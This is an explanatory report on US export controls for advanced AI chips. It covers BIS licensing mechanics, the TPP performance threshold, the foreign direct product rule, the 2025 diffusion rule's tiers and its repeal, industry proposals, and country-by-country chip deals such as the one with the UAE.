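# Conditions on AI chip exports: allied cooperation and the treatment of state-linked developers

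## How US controls on AI chips work

The United States restricts who may buy, and in some cases who may use, the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The restrictions date from October 2022 and are aimed mainly at China. Over time, Washington has also used them as bargaining tools. It has offered easier access to governments that cooperate with it, pressed allies to adopt matching controls, and tried to keep Chinese AI hardware out of countries that want American chips. It also considers the home country of a buyer's owners as well as the buyer's own location. The government applies all of these conditions through one export licensing system, much of which predates the AI boom.

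The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US controls on AI chips. It handles "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses, while the State Department licenses weapons and the Treasury runs financial sanctions. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. When it revised the chip controls, BIS (2023) justified them by saying that advanced chips help a country develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. It added that China wants the chips for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS does not always write the rules itself. BIS (2026) says it issued its November 2026 rule on remote use of chips at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which also wrote the rule.

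### Exports, reexports and transfers

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export mainly as a shipment or transmission out of the United States, but also includes the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, a reexport moves a controlled item from one foreign country to another. If the item only passes through a country on its way, only the final destination counts. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines a transfer (in-country) as a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country.

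A US-made item stays under US rules however many times it changes hands, according to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* (2015). Exports, reexports and in-country transfers can all need US permission. For example, a dealer in Texas who ships a rack of AI servers to Singapore is exporting it. If the Singaporean buyer then sells the rack to a firm in Malaysia and ships it there, that is a reexport. It is a transfer if the Malaysian firm sells the rack to another buyer in Malaysia, or keeps it but puts it to a different use.

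For years, US export controls did not cover renting out remote access to AI chips, because the hardware itself did not move. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014, but its November 2026 interim final rule on remote access narrows the gap.

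### Requirements, review policies and exceptions

Lawyers in this field distinguish between whether an item is "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), which is a question of jurisdiction, and whether a particular deal needs an export licence. A licence is government permission for a particular export, and many goods that are subject to the regulations can be exported without one. Three kinds of provision govern export licences.

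Under a licence requirement, the seller must apply for a licence before shipping. Officials weigh the application under a review policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review with no presumption. The seller can use the policy to judge what to expect. A licence exception allows the seller to ship without applying if the deal meets set terms.

In October 2023, BIS revised the controls to extend the licence requirement for AI chips beyond China and Macau to many more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It set a presumption of approval for most of the added countries and a presumption of denial for Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. It also created an exception, Notified Advanced Computing, that lets sellers ship certain weaker chips after giving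 BIS advance notice.

A government can change who gets chips without changing the requirement to apply for a license. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. This changed sellers' chances of approval, though they still had to apply.

### What a control can attach to

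The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can restrict an export based on the item, the destination, the end user or the end use. A seller has to check all four, because any one of them can be grounds for a restriction.

The controls depend first on the item being exported. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List that gives each kind of controlled good a classification number. Nvidia's H100, which was used for many of the AI systems of 2023 and 2024, falls under 3A090, an entry that BIS created in October 2022 for high-performance chips. That entry does not cover ordinary laptop processors.

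Once the item is classified, the seller looks up the destination. An H100 going to a German company's data centre in Frankfurt usually needs no licence, but the same chip going to Shanghai needs one.

Whether an export needs a licence can also depend on the end user. BIS's best-known instrument for this is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. For most of them, the requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary items that are not on the Commerce Control List. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, is on the list, so a seller needs a licence to send it even a modest chip. A listed company can get around the requirement by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 BIS extended the requirement to any firm at least half owned by listed companies, but it suspended the change that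 November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

For AI chips, BIS has a broader test that doesn't depend on naming companies. If the ultimate parent, the company at the top of an ownership chain, has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, its subsidiaries need a licence wherever they are. BIS therefore treats a data-centre company in Frankfurt with a parent in Beijing much like a buyer in Beijing. The test took effect on 17 November 2023, yet BIS found it necessary to restate it two and a half years later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Headquarters is a crude measure of state influence. It covers private Chinese start-ups as well as state-owned arms makers, but misses a firm with its headquarters in Singapore whose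 money and engineers come from China.

End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. A chip too weak to fall under 3A090 still needs a licence if the seller knows it will go into a supercomputer in China. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the October 2022 rules as a break with past practice on end-use controls. These had until then dealt with weapons of mass destruction, but BIS now applied one to the making of advanced chips in China.

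The controls depend largely on what the seller knows. The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot simply ignore signs of a problem, and BIS publishes lists of warning signs that should prompt questions. Still, the first check on any shipment is the diligence of the seller, who earns money if the deal goes through.

### Measuring a chip

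BIS needs a test for which chips are powerful enough to put on its control list. Its first test, in October 2022, combined a chip's processing speed with the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, and sold it in China. According to CSIS, BIS later judged that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train R1, the reasoning model that set off a fall in US stocks in January 2025.

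In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and built the entry around total processing performance (TPP). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. A multiply-accumulate (multiply two numbers, add a third) is the basic step of neural-network arithmetic. Chip makers' data sheets count it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The calculation is therefore the data sheet's operations per second multiplied by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number processed. BIS uses the figure for dense arithmetic. Data sheets often print a figure twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros.

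Nvidia lists a dense 8-bit rate of about 1,979 trillion operations per second for the most powerful version of the H100. Multiplying that rate, in trillions, by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 16-bit rate is half as high, about 989 trillion, so multiplying it by 16 gives the same TPP. The formula includes bit length so that a chip doesn't look stronger or weaker merely because of the precision at which it was measured. If the results differ between precisions, the highest one counts.

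The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 revision, performs about 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 296 × 8, or 2,368.

The main threshold in 3A090 is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A lower band begins at 2,400, just above the H20's 2,368. BIS also applies a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. This measure is meant to stop makers from selling small, efficient chips that buyers could combine. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more falls under 3A090 if its performance density reaches 3.2. The H20's is about 2.9 because the chip is large relative to its performance.

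A numerical threshold gives sellers certainty, but it also lets them design chips to fall just within it. The H20 is too close to two of the thresholds for that to be an accident. Total processing performance (TPP) also measures only arithmetic, so it doesn't count the H20's fast memory, which matters a good deal for running trained models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can go beyond its thresholds by telling a company directly that a given product needs a licence, as the US government did in April 2025 for sales of the H20 to China.

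US controls first used total processing performance (TPP) to measure single chips, and now also use it to measure whole buildings. The November 2026 rule on remote use applies above an aggregate of 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s.

Companies complained early on that the system was too hard to follow. BIS received 43 sets of comments on the October 2022 rule. One commenter said that only a small group of specialists could understand it, and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or give up lawful trade to be safe. BIS disagreed that so few people could understand the rule, but simplified the chip entry anyway. It was less receptive to requests for more notice, arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Some evidence supports that worry. According to CSIS, DeepSeek reportedly trained a strong model released in May 2024 on Nvidia A100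 chips that it had stockpiled before the 2022 controls took effect.

### Reaching goods made outside the United States

The H100 is an American chip design manufactured in Taiwan, and it may go from there to a data centre in Malaysia without entering the United States. The US government needs a separate legal basis to control such goods.

The older basis for US jurisdiction over a foreign-made product is the share of its value that comes from controlled US parts. Under the *de minimis* rule in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, that share must exceed 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations such as Iran. This rule would therefore not stop a $10 million foreign machine with $1 million of controlled US parts from going to China.

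The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) asks about a product's ancestry instead. Through it, the United States claims control over foreign-made goods produced with US technology, software or components. There are several versions for different goods and buyers. The one for chipmaking equipment shows the reasoning well. Imagine a machine that deposits thin films on silicon wafers. A Singaporean company builds it in Singapore and sells it to a chip factory in Shanghai, and no American firm takes part. The seller has to work through these steps:

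1. Is the machine of a kind that the rule covers? BIS lists the types by classification number, and advanced deposition machines are among them.
2. Does it have the necessary link to the United States? It does if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software. It also does if the factory that built it, or an essential piece of equipment in that factory, is itself such a product. And since December 2024 the link exists if the machine merely contains a component from a factory of that sort.
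3. Is it going to Macau or a D:5 country? Shanghai qualifies.
4. If all three answers are yes, the machine is subject to US rules. The seller then checks separately whether this sale needs a licence and whether any exclusion or exception applies.

The component test in the second step accounts for most of the rule's reach, because almost any modern machine has chips in its control electronics and almost any chip factory uses some American equipment. CSIS concludes that the December 2024 version in effect treats every chip in the world as US-origin. The value of the American contribution no longer matters. Our $10 million machine, which easily passed the content test, now needs a US licence because it has a circuit board with chips on it.

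AI chips have their own version, which is even wider in one respect because it applies whatever the chips' destination. It covers chips of the 3A090 class that come from specified US technology, or from a plant that uses equipment derived from that technology. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS kept this worldwide reach in November 2026 even as it removed most of the rule that had sorted countries into tiers. BIS does not require a licence for every destination, but this reach lets it add a country to the licensing list whenever it chooses.

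BIS has no police powers abroad, but it can impose civil penalties on foreign companies that break its rules and cut them off from US exports. A toolmaker that depends on American parts, software and servicing would struggle to survive being cut off. The threat is weaker against a firm that buys little from the United States, so it gives every foreign supplier a reason to buy less.

BIS also relaxes some controls when an ally has its own. It applies a zero threshold for US content to certain lithography machines (which print circuit patterns onto silicon) bound for advanced chip production, so any US content brings them under US export rules. BIS waives the zero threshold if the country that first exports the machine has put it on its own control list, and a footnote names Japan and the Netherlands as having done so. This is a small, early example of a conditional control.

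### Who supplies what

No country can make an advanced AI chip alone. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the leading chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates most of them. The high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor comes mainly from two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung. TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for cutting-edge chips. Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron supply other essential tools, including those that coat and develop the wafers, as do American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. The consulting firm Accenture, which CSIS cites, estimated that a typical chip's inputs could cross international borders 70 times or more before the product reaches a customer.

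The United States is strong in chip design and some chipmaking tools but relies on other countries for the rest. If it stops its own toolmakers from selling to a Chinese factory, a Japanese or Dutch competitor can take the order. This is called backfilling. American companies dislike it because they lose the sale, and supporters of the controls dislike it because China still gets the machine. A US official conceded to Reuters after October 2022 that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

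The established channels for allies to join US controls are slow. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international body for dual-use controls, adds items only by consensus, usually once a year, and Russia is a member. CSIS estimates that adding an item can take up to three years, and the group's founding document rules out measures aimed at any particular state. Allies can legislate on their own, as Japan and the Netherlands did in 2023, but their firms lose Chinese customers and Washington does not compensate them. Beijing has also threatened to retaliate. Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, said "China won't just swallow this" as the Dutch moved towards the American position.

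Washington must choose between persuading allies and overriding them. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) makes overriding them legally possible, and the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress, would use that kind of pressure to make allies match US controls on chipmaking tools. But a US rule that covers a Dutch factory's exports still works better when Dutch customs officers enforce it.

### Timeline

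- 7 October 2022: BIS releases the first broad controls on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools for China.
- 23 July 2023: Japan adds advanced chipmaking equipment to its own control list.
- 17 November 2023: BIS's October revision takes effect, bringing in TPP and the ultimate-parent test.
- 9 September 2024: The Netherlands adds further lithography machines to its control list.
- 2 December 2024: BIS creates new FDPRs for chipmaking tools, controls high-bandwidth memory and adds 140 companies to the Entity List.
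- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the three-tier diffusion rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule.
- 30 September 2025: BIS extends the Entity List to firms that listed companies own by half or more.
- 10 November 2025: BIS suspends that extension for a year.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moves some chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
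- 31 May 2026: BIS restates that the ultimate-parent test applies to subsidiaries anywhere in the world.
- 9 November 2026: BIS prolongs the suspension of the half-ownership rule to 10 January 2027.
- 19 November 2026: BIS's rule on remote use of chips takes effect and removes most of the diffusion rule.
- December 2026: BIS is taking public comments on the remote-use rule, with a deadline of 19 January 2027.

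## Sorting countries into tiers by their conduct

In January 2025, days before President Joe Biden left office, BIS published the diffusion rule, which put every country into one of three groups for access to AI chips. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, but exempted some buyers, rationed chips to others and kept the existing near-ban on exports to China. BIS never enforced the rule and removed most of it in November 2026. It remains the most detailed scheme of conditional access that the US government has written, and companies that wanted a different policy mostly used its concepts to argue for one.

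### How the diffusion rule sorted an order

The regulation divided countries into three groups, which lawyers call tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Tier 3 was Macau and Country Group D:5. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* names 22 countries in D:5, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Haiti and the Central African Republic. Tier 2 was every other country, including the NATO members Poland, Portugal and Greece, as well as Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Brazil.

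The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the 18 as places that protect technology well and whose technology ecosystems fit US security and foreign policy interests. That is partly a judgement about conduct, but the regulation contains no test for conduct and no procedure for a Tier 2 country to move up.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulation, shows how a seller would have handled an order for chips of the H100's class. Leaving out some special cases, the steps were:

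1. If the chips are going to a Tier 3 country, or the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in one, the seller needs a licence and BIS presumes denial, however small the order.
2. If the destination and the ultimate parent's headquarters are both in Tier 1, the seller needs no licence. The buyer signs a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to firms from outside Tier 1 without BIS's permission.
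3. If the buyer is a data-centre operator that BIS has approved in advance, the seller ships without a licence, up to that operator's own limit.
4. If the buyer will receive no more than 26.9 million TPP in the calendar year, counting shipments from all sellers, the seller needs no licence. That is about 1,700 H100s.
5. Any other order needs a licence. For a Tier 2 country, BIS presumes approval until the country reaches a cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and then refuses.

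The cap applied to the cumulative total for 2025 to 2027 and excluded chips that had arrived before 2025. Every Tier 2 country had the same cap, whether it was as large as India or as small as Iceland. BIS counted licences against the cap in the order it approved them. To discourage companies from reserving a share they might not use, BIS required a purchase order with each application and generally limited these licences to one year.

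The small-order exception in step 4 was meant for universities, hospitals and research organisations, and the White House expected it to cover the overwhelming majority of orders. It was the easiest part of the rule to abuse. These chips did not count towards the national cap, so thirty unrelated buyers could together have imported as much computing power in one year as the cap allowed a country over three years. BIS tried to limit this by treating a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer, but a smuggler could still set up several firms with no visible common owner. Sellers had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s), but for smaller shipments they only had to send the buyer's certificate within 30 days of shipping.

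### Approved operators

Companies that ran large data centres could escape the national caps by becoming what the regulation calls validated end users. There were two kinds.

A universal operator had to have its headquarters in Tier 1, and a single approval covered its data centres anywhere outside Tier 3. Its limits were percentages of all the controlled computing power that it and its affiliates owned. It could put at most 25 per cent outside Tier 1, and at most 7 per cent in any one country outside Tier 1. An American operator also had to keep at least half in the United States. A US cloud company with a million H100s could therefore install up to 250,000 across Tier 2, with no more than 70,000 in one country, and had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

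A national operator could come from Tier 1 or Tier 2 but needed a separate approval for each country where it built. Its limit was an absolute amount that rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) at the start of 2025 to 5.064 billion TPP (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of a company that first buys under ordinary licences, which count against the host country's cap, and stops drawing on that cap after it wins national approval.

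The two kinds of limit would have diverged over time, because a universal operator's allowance grew whenever the company bought more chips at home, while a national operator's followed a schedule that BIS had fixed in advance. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the aim was to keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI in the United States and closely allied countries while letting American AI spread.

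BIS required both kinds of operator to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding US government security standard for cloud services, and to have an accredited outside assessor confirm it every year. They also had to cut ties with Tier 3 militaries, report their chip holdings twice a year and admit inspectors. The building had to have no windows in its server core and either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. National applicants also had to list their customers and explain how they would prove that chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

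The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. BIS required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations, and presumed denial if the recipient came from outside Tier 1. It exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one, so the control would have loosened as open models improved.

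### What a government could gain by signing

If a Tier 2 government gave assurances to Washington, BIS could as much as double its country's cap, to 1.58 billion TPP. According to the White House, these arrangements would align the country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. The regulation does not spell out the terms, and its list of signatory governments was blank at publication.

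The guidelines for operators contained a second benefit. A company from a Tier 2 country could become a national operator only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, and BIS could revoke the approval if either side withdrew. Under another, looser passage of the regulation, officials "may" seek assurances first. An example using Poland and invented orders shows how much signing an arrangement could be worth by the end of 2026.

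| | No arrangement | Arrangement with the full increase |
|---|---|---|
| National cap | 790 million TPP | 1.58 billion TPP |
| A university buys 1,500 H100s in a year | No licence needed; cap unaffected | No licence needed; cap unaffected |
| Two unapproved cloud companies each order 30,000 H100s | The first order fits; the second reaches the cap after about 20,000 | Both fit, with room for about 40,000 more |
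| A Polish company seeks national-operator status | Ineligible under the guidelines | May apply, for up to 4.27 billion TPP (about 270,000 H100s) |
| A universal operator that owns a million H100s builds in Poland | Up to 70,000 | Up to 70,000 |

National approval was a bigger gain than the doubled cap, because it could let one Polish company hold more than five times as many chips as the basic cap allowed the whole country. The arrangement was therefore worth most to governments that wanted a national champion. The incentive was weaker for a government that only wanted computing power on its territory and did not mind who owned it, because an American universal operator could bring in more chips than the basic cap without the Polish government signing anything.

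The regulation is much less clear about how BIS would have enforced governments' commitments. It covers company inspections at length, but sets no schedule or standard for checking whether a signatory had tightened its customs controls, and no penalty short of ending the arrangement.

### OpenAI's proposal

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, proposed keeping three tiers but changing the test for entering them. The proposal was part of OpenAI's 13 March 2025 submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting ideas for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It starts from market share, counting the whole world except China and its few allies as the total market. Lehane wants the government to help as many countries as possible commit to building their AI on "democratic rails".

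To qualify for Tier I, a country would have to commit to "democratic AI principles" by deploying AI in ways that give its citizens more freedom, and pose a relatively low risk of diversion. Tier I countries would have no caps on computing power. OpenAI lists three such principles: free and fair competition; freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools, in exchange for following clear safety standards; and preventing governments from using AI to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states.

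Tier II would shrink to countries with a history of failing to stop controlled chips and other American technology from reaching Tier III. The United States would publish how it judges whether a country is ready to move up, and help its government strengthen security in the meantime. Tier III would be China and a small group of countries aligned with it. A later passage defines Tier III as China and any other country under a US arms embargo, which is a different set. Haiti, for example, is under the embargo but is not aligned with China and has diplomatic relations with Taiwan.

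OpenAI suggests these conditions for data centres in Tier I:

- They would have no relationships with Tier III military or intelligence services, and would do no work for those services or for human rights violators.
- They would use no Chinese-made equipment, and none of the Chinese models that OpenAI considers a privacy or security risk.
- Entities with headquarters in Tier I would keep corporate control.
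- Operators would maintain and keep updating their cybersecurity, protection of model weights and staff vetting, ideally to standards shared across Tier I governments.

A buyer in Tier II could get advanced chips by meeting the same requirements and adding extra corporate governance controls, which Lehane does not define, and technical protection against diversion. Such protection could include hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into the equipment that might, for example, reveal where a chip is.

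Corporate control is the most consequential item on the list. If a data centre in a Tier II country has to meet the Tier I requirements, a company from that country cannot control it. The diffusion rule gave local companies a route through national-operator status. OpenAI's version is more generous to most countries but harder on local owners in the few that remain in Tier II. Lehane says policy "could" include these conditions, so some of them may have been negotiable.

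The tiers also leave a gap because they depend on both a country's political commitments and its record on chip diversion. A country with democratic commitments and a clean record belongs in Tier I, and one with a bad record belongs in Tier II whatever its politics. But a country that rejects the principles and has never let chips be diverted fits neither description, unless it is aligned with China. Several governments with money for data centres might fall into that gap.

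### What other companies and think tanks wanted

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted the rule tightened in places. Its March 2025 submission to the same White House office kept the tiers and the caps but asked the administration to consider lowering the 1,700-chip exception, which it regarded as an opening for smugglers. It also wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. The agreement would require them to align their export controls with those of the United States, act against smuggling to China and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. Government agreements were thus the main instrument in Anthropic's proposal, while OpenAI's only implied that governments would commit to certain principles.

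Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 for dropping the numerical limits on Tier 2 and keeping the security standards for data centres. He objected that the middle tier included friends such as Poland, Switzerland and Israel, whose customers could no longer be sure of getting enough American computing power and might turn to China. Google argued more narrowly in its submission that the rule put a disproportionate burden on American cloud providers, and did not propose a detailed set of tiers to replace the old ones.

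Think tank analysts also disagreed about the rule. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, warned when it came out that countries forced to choose between the United States and China might prefer the supplier that was not threatening to cut them off. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, was more sympathetic to the rule and doubted that China could soon export enough advanced chips to replace the American supply.

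All the companies had money at stake. OpenAI sells its services across most of the world and needs computing power near its customers, so it gains from the end of national caps. A ban on Chinese models would also remove cheap competitors. Microsoft and Google run data centres in many Tier 2 countries, where the 7 per cent limit would have bound them directly. Microsoft also wanted to keep security standards that it could meet more easily than small local rivals could. Anthropic relied mainly on its cloud partners' data centres and did not sell chips or general cloud services, so foreign caps would have hurt it less. Tighter controls would also have held back its Chinese competitors.

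The companies' interests are a reason to check their arguments, but not to dismiss them. Cloud companies probably know better than BIS which customers are asking about Chinese alternatives. Anthropic's point about small orders follows from the arithmetic of the exception, regardless of who makes it. The companies' interests are more useful for identifying what each submission leaves out. Microsoft said little in favor of the caps as a backstop if the security checks failed, and OpenAI did not discuss what its ownership condition would mean for companies in Tier II.

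### Can Washington verify a democratic commitment?

Parts of OpenAI's test are fairly easy to check. US officials can inspect data centres, compare chip serial numbers with sales records and look at how a country's customs service handles suspicious shipments. The evidence will be incomplete, but everyone can agree on what counts as a missing server.

The democratic half is harder to verify. A government can easily sign a statement of principles, and the conduct that would break it, such as using AI to track dissidents, is usually secret. Lehane promises a transparent process for countries moving from Tier II to Tier I, but does not name who would judge a country's record on freedom or what evidence would count against it. A White House that wants to sell chips would be tempted to accept weak promises. Two months after the submission, OpenAI announced a large data-centre project in the United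 Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. The project may be a sound way to keep the Gulf on American technology, but it suggests how loosely "democratic" could be interpreted.

A defender of the plan could reply that it does not have to rely on the commitment alone. OpenAI's conditions also bar data centres from serving human rights violators, and an operator that could lose contracts and chips is easier to discipline than a state. The diffusion rule similarly made approved operators responsible for preventing uses such as unlawful surveillance. Holding operators responsible helps most where they run the AI service themselves. A company that rents out only computing power often knows little about what its customers do with it, and closer monitoring would worry honest customers.

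Promises by Tier I governments are hard to enforce because their countries have no caps that Washington could lower gradually after a lapse. The main sanction is to demote the whole country, which would hurt American sellers and cause a diplomatic row, so officials would be reluctant to do it over anything short of a scandal. Withholding chips from individual data centres would be milder, but it would punish the company and not necessarily the government that broke its promise.

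### Would the middle tier deter diversion?

Under the diffusion rule, a Tier 2 government that cracked down on smuggling had the same cap as a neighbour whose dealers shipped servers on to China, unless it also signed an arrangement. OpenAI's test would tie a country's status to its record, which would give its government a more direct reason to act.

It could also give a government a reason not to look hard for diversion. Investigations bring diversion to light, and a country that prosecutes smugglers creates a public record that a laxer one avoids. Lehane's wording partly addresses this, since the test is a history of failing to prevent diversion, and a government that catches smugglers can argue that it is preventing it. For that to work, BIS would have to judge how a government responds to cases, not just count them. It would also need a rule for how long a bad record lasts, which Lehane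 does not set.

The other worry is that restrictions send countries to Chinese suppliers. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, a newsletter for investors, claims that the diffusion rule drove allied governments to negotiate with non-American suppliers. If so, they were reacting to the prospect of limits, since BIS never applied any. OpenAI makes the milder argument that China would use infrastructure money to win countries over. It proposes moving most of them into Tier I. That would leave fewer countries with a grievance, but those still in Tier II would be the ones whose traders already have channels to China.

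Whether they would actually switch depends on what China can sell them. Heim's reply has some force, because a threat to withhold American chips is credible while the alternative is scarce or much worse. The threat loses value as Chinese supply improves. A country could also switch only in part, buying Chinese hardware for government services and renting American cloud capacity for everything else. BIS never turned a buyer away under a cap, so neither prediction has been tested directly. A smaller middle tier seems safer on this point because it puts fewer relationships at risk while keeping pressure on the places where chips go missing. The case for it is weaker if smugglers can easily move to a Tier I country, where nobody counts the chips.

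### How the rule ended

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. BIS received 67 public comments. On 13 May, two days before the compliance deadline, it announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the requirements would have stifled American innovation by burdening companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and from US partners and allies in the months before the announcement.

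The complaint about status had some basis. The rule divided the European Union, with Germany in Tier 1 and Poland in Tier 2, and gave Tier 2 governments no published way to move to Tier 1. Neither reason addresses whether the caps would have reduced diversion.

The announcement did not repeal the diffusion rule, and the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. In November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the May press release was itself a "rule". Chemical Facility Security News reported that BIS sent a measure rescinding parts of the diffusion rule to the White House for review on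 26 February 2026 (*BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026) but withdrew it on 13 March (*BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found that the rule was still in the regulations that summer.

Some of the rule's provisions restated older BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster notes that exporters could not be sure whether those parts still applied. A company that ignored the whole rule was relying on a promise not to enforce it, which a later administration might not honour.

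BIS formally ended the tier system on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It deleted the worldwide licence requirement, the list of 18 favoured partners, the national caps, the small-order exception, the approved-operator programme for data centres and the controls on model weights. Poland no longer has a cap, and a Polish-owned cloud company can generally buy 30,000 H100s without a licence unless it supplies computing power to Chinese companies on a large scale.

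BIS applies the FDPR to AI chips worldwide, but it kept an exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which OpenAI had asked it to preserve. The exception lets sellers send controlled chips and related technology to private companies abroad for development, production or storage without a licence, as long as neither the company nor the final customer is from China or another embargoed country. Without it, chip companies would need licences for routine steps in their international supply chains.

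The idea of singling out countries by their record on diversion also survived. BIS now requires licences for five more countries because it considers their risk of diversion higher, but it exempts buyers whose ultimate parent is American, subject to reporting. This is closer to OpenAI's Tier II than to the old middle tier, except that a French or Japanese owner would satisfy OpenAI's ownership condition but does not qualify a buyer for the BIS exemption.

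## Trading chip access for investment, security promises and purchases

While the diffusion rule went unenforced, the Trump administration bargained over AI chips one country at a time. Governments offered investment in the United States, large purchases or promises about security, and the Commerce Department approved exports in return. In early 2026 officials drafted a rule that would have applied similar demands to every country, including allies, but withdrew it within weeks.

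Washington can only bargain this way with countries whose buyers need a licence. After May 2025, BIS enforced its AI chip licence requirement only for destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in the favoured groups A:5 or A:6, as it states in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Group D:4, which is based on missile-technology concerns, included the Gulf states. A cloud company in Poland needed no licence, so the Polish government had no need to negotiate for chip access.

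### The United Arab Emirates

President Donald Trump announced the first of these agreements, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, two days after BIS said it would rescind the diffusion rule. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), its centrepiece is a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus, the largest outside the United States. G42, a state-run AI company from Abu Dhabi, is to build the campus and operate it with American partners.

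In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). This was in addition to an earlier pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* instead describes the commitment as one dollar for American AI infrastructure for every dollar the UAE spends on its own.

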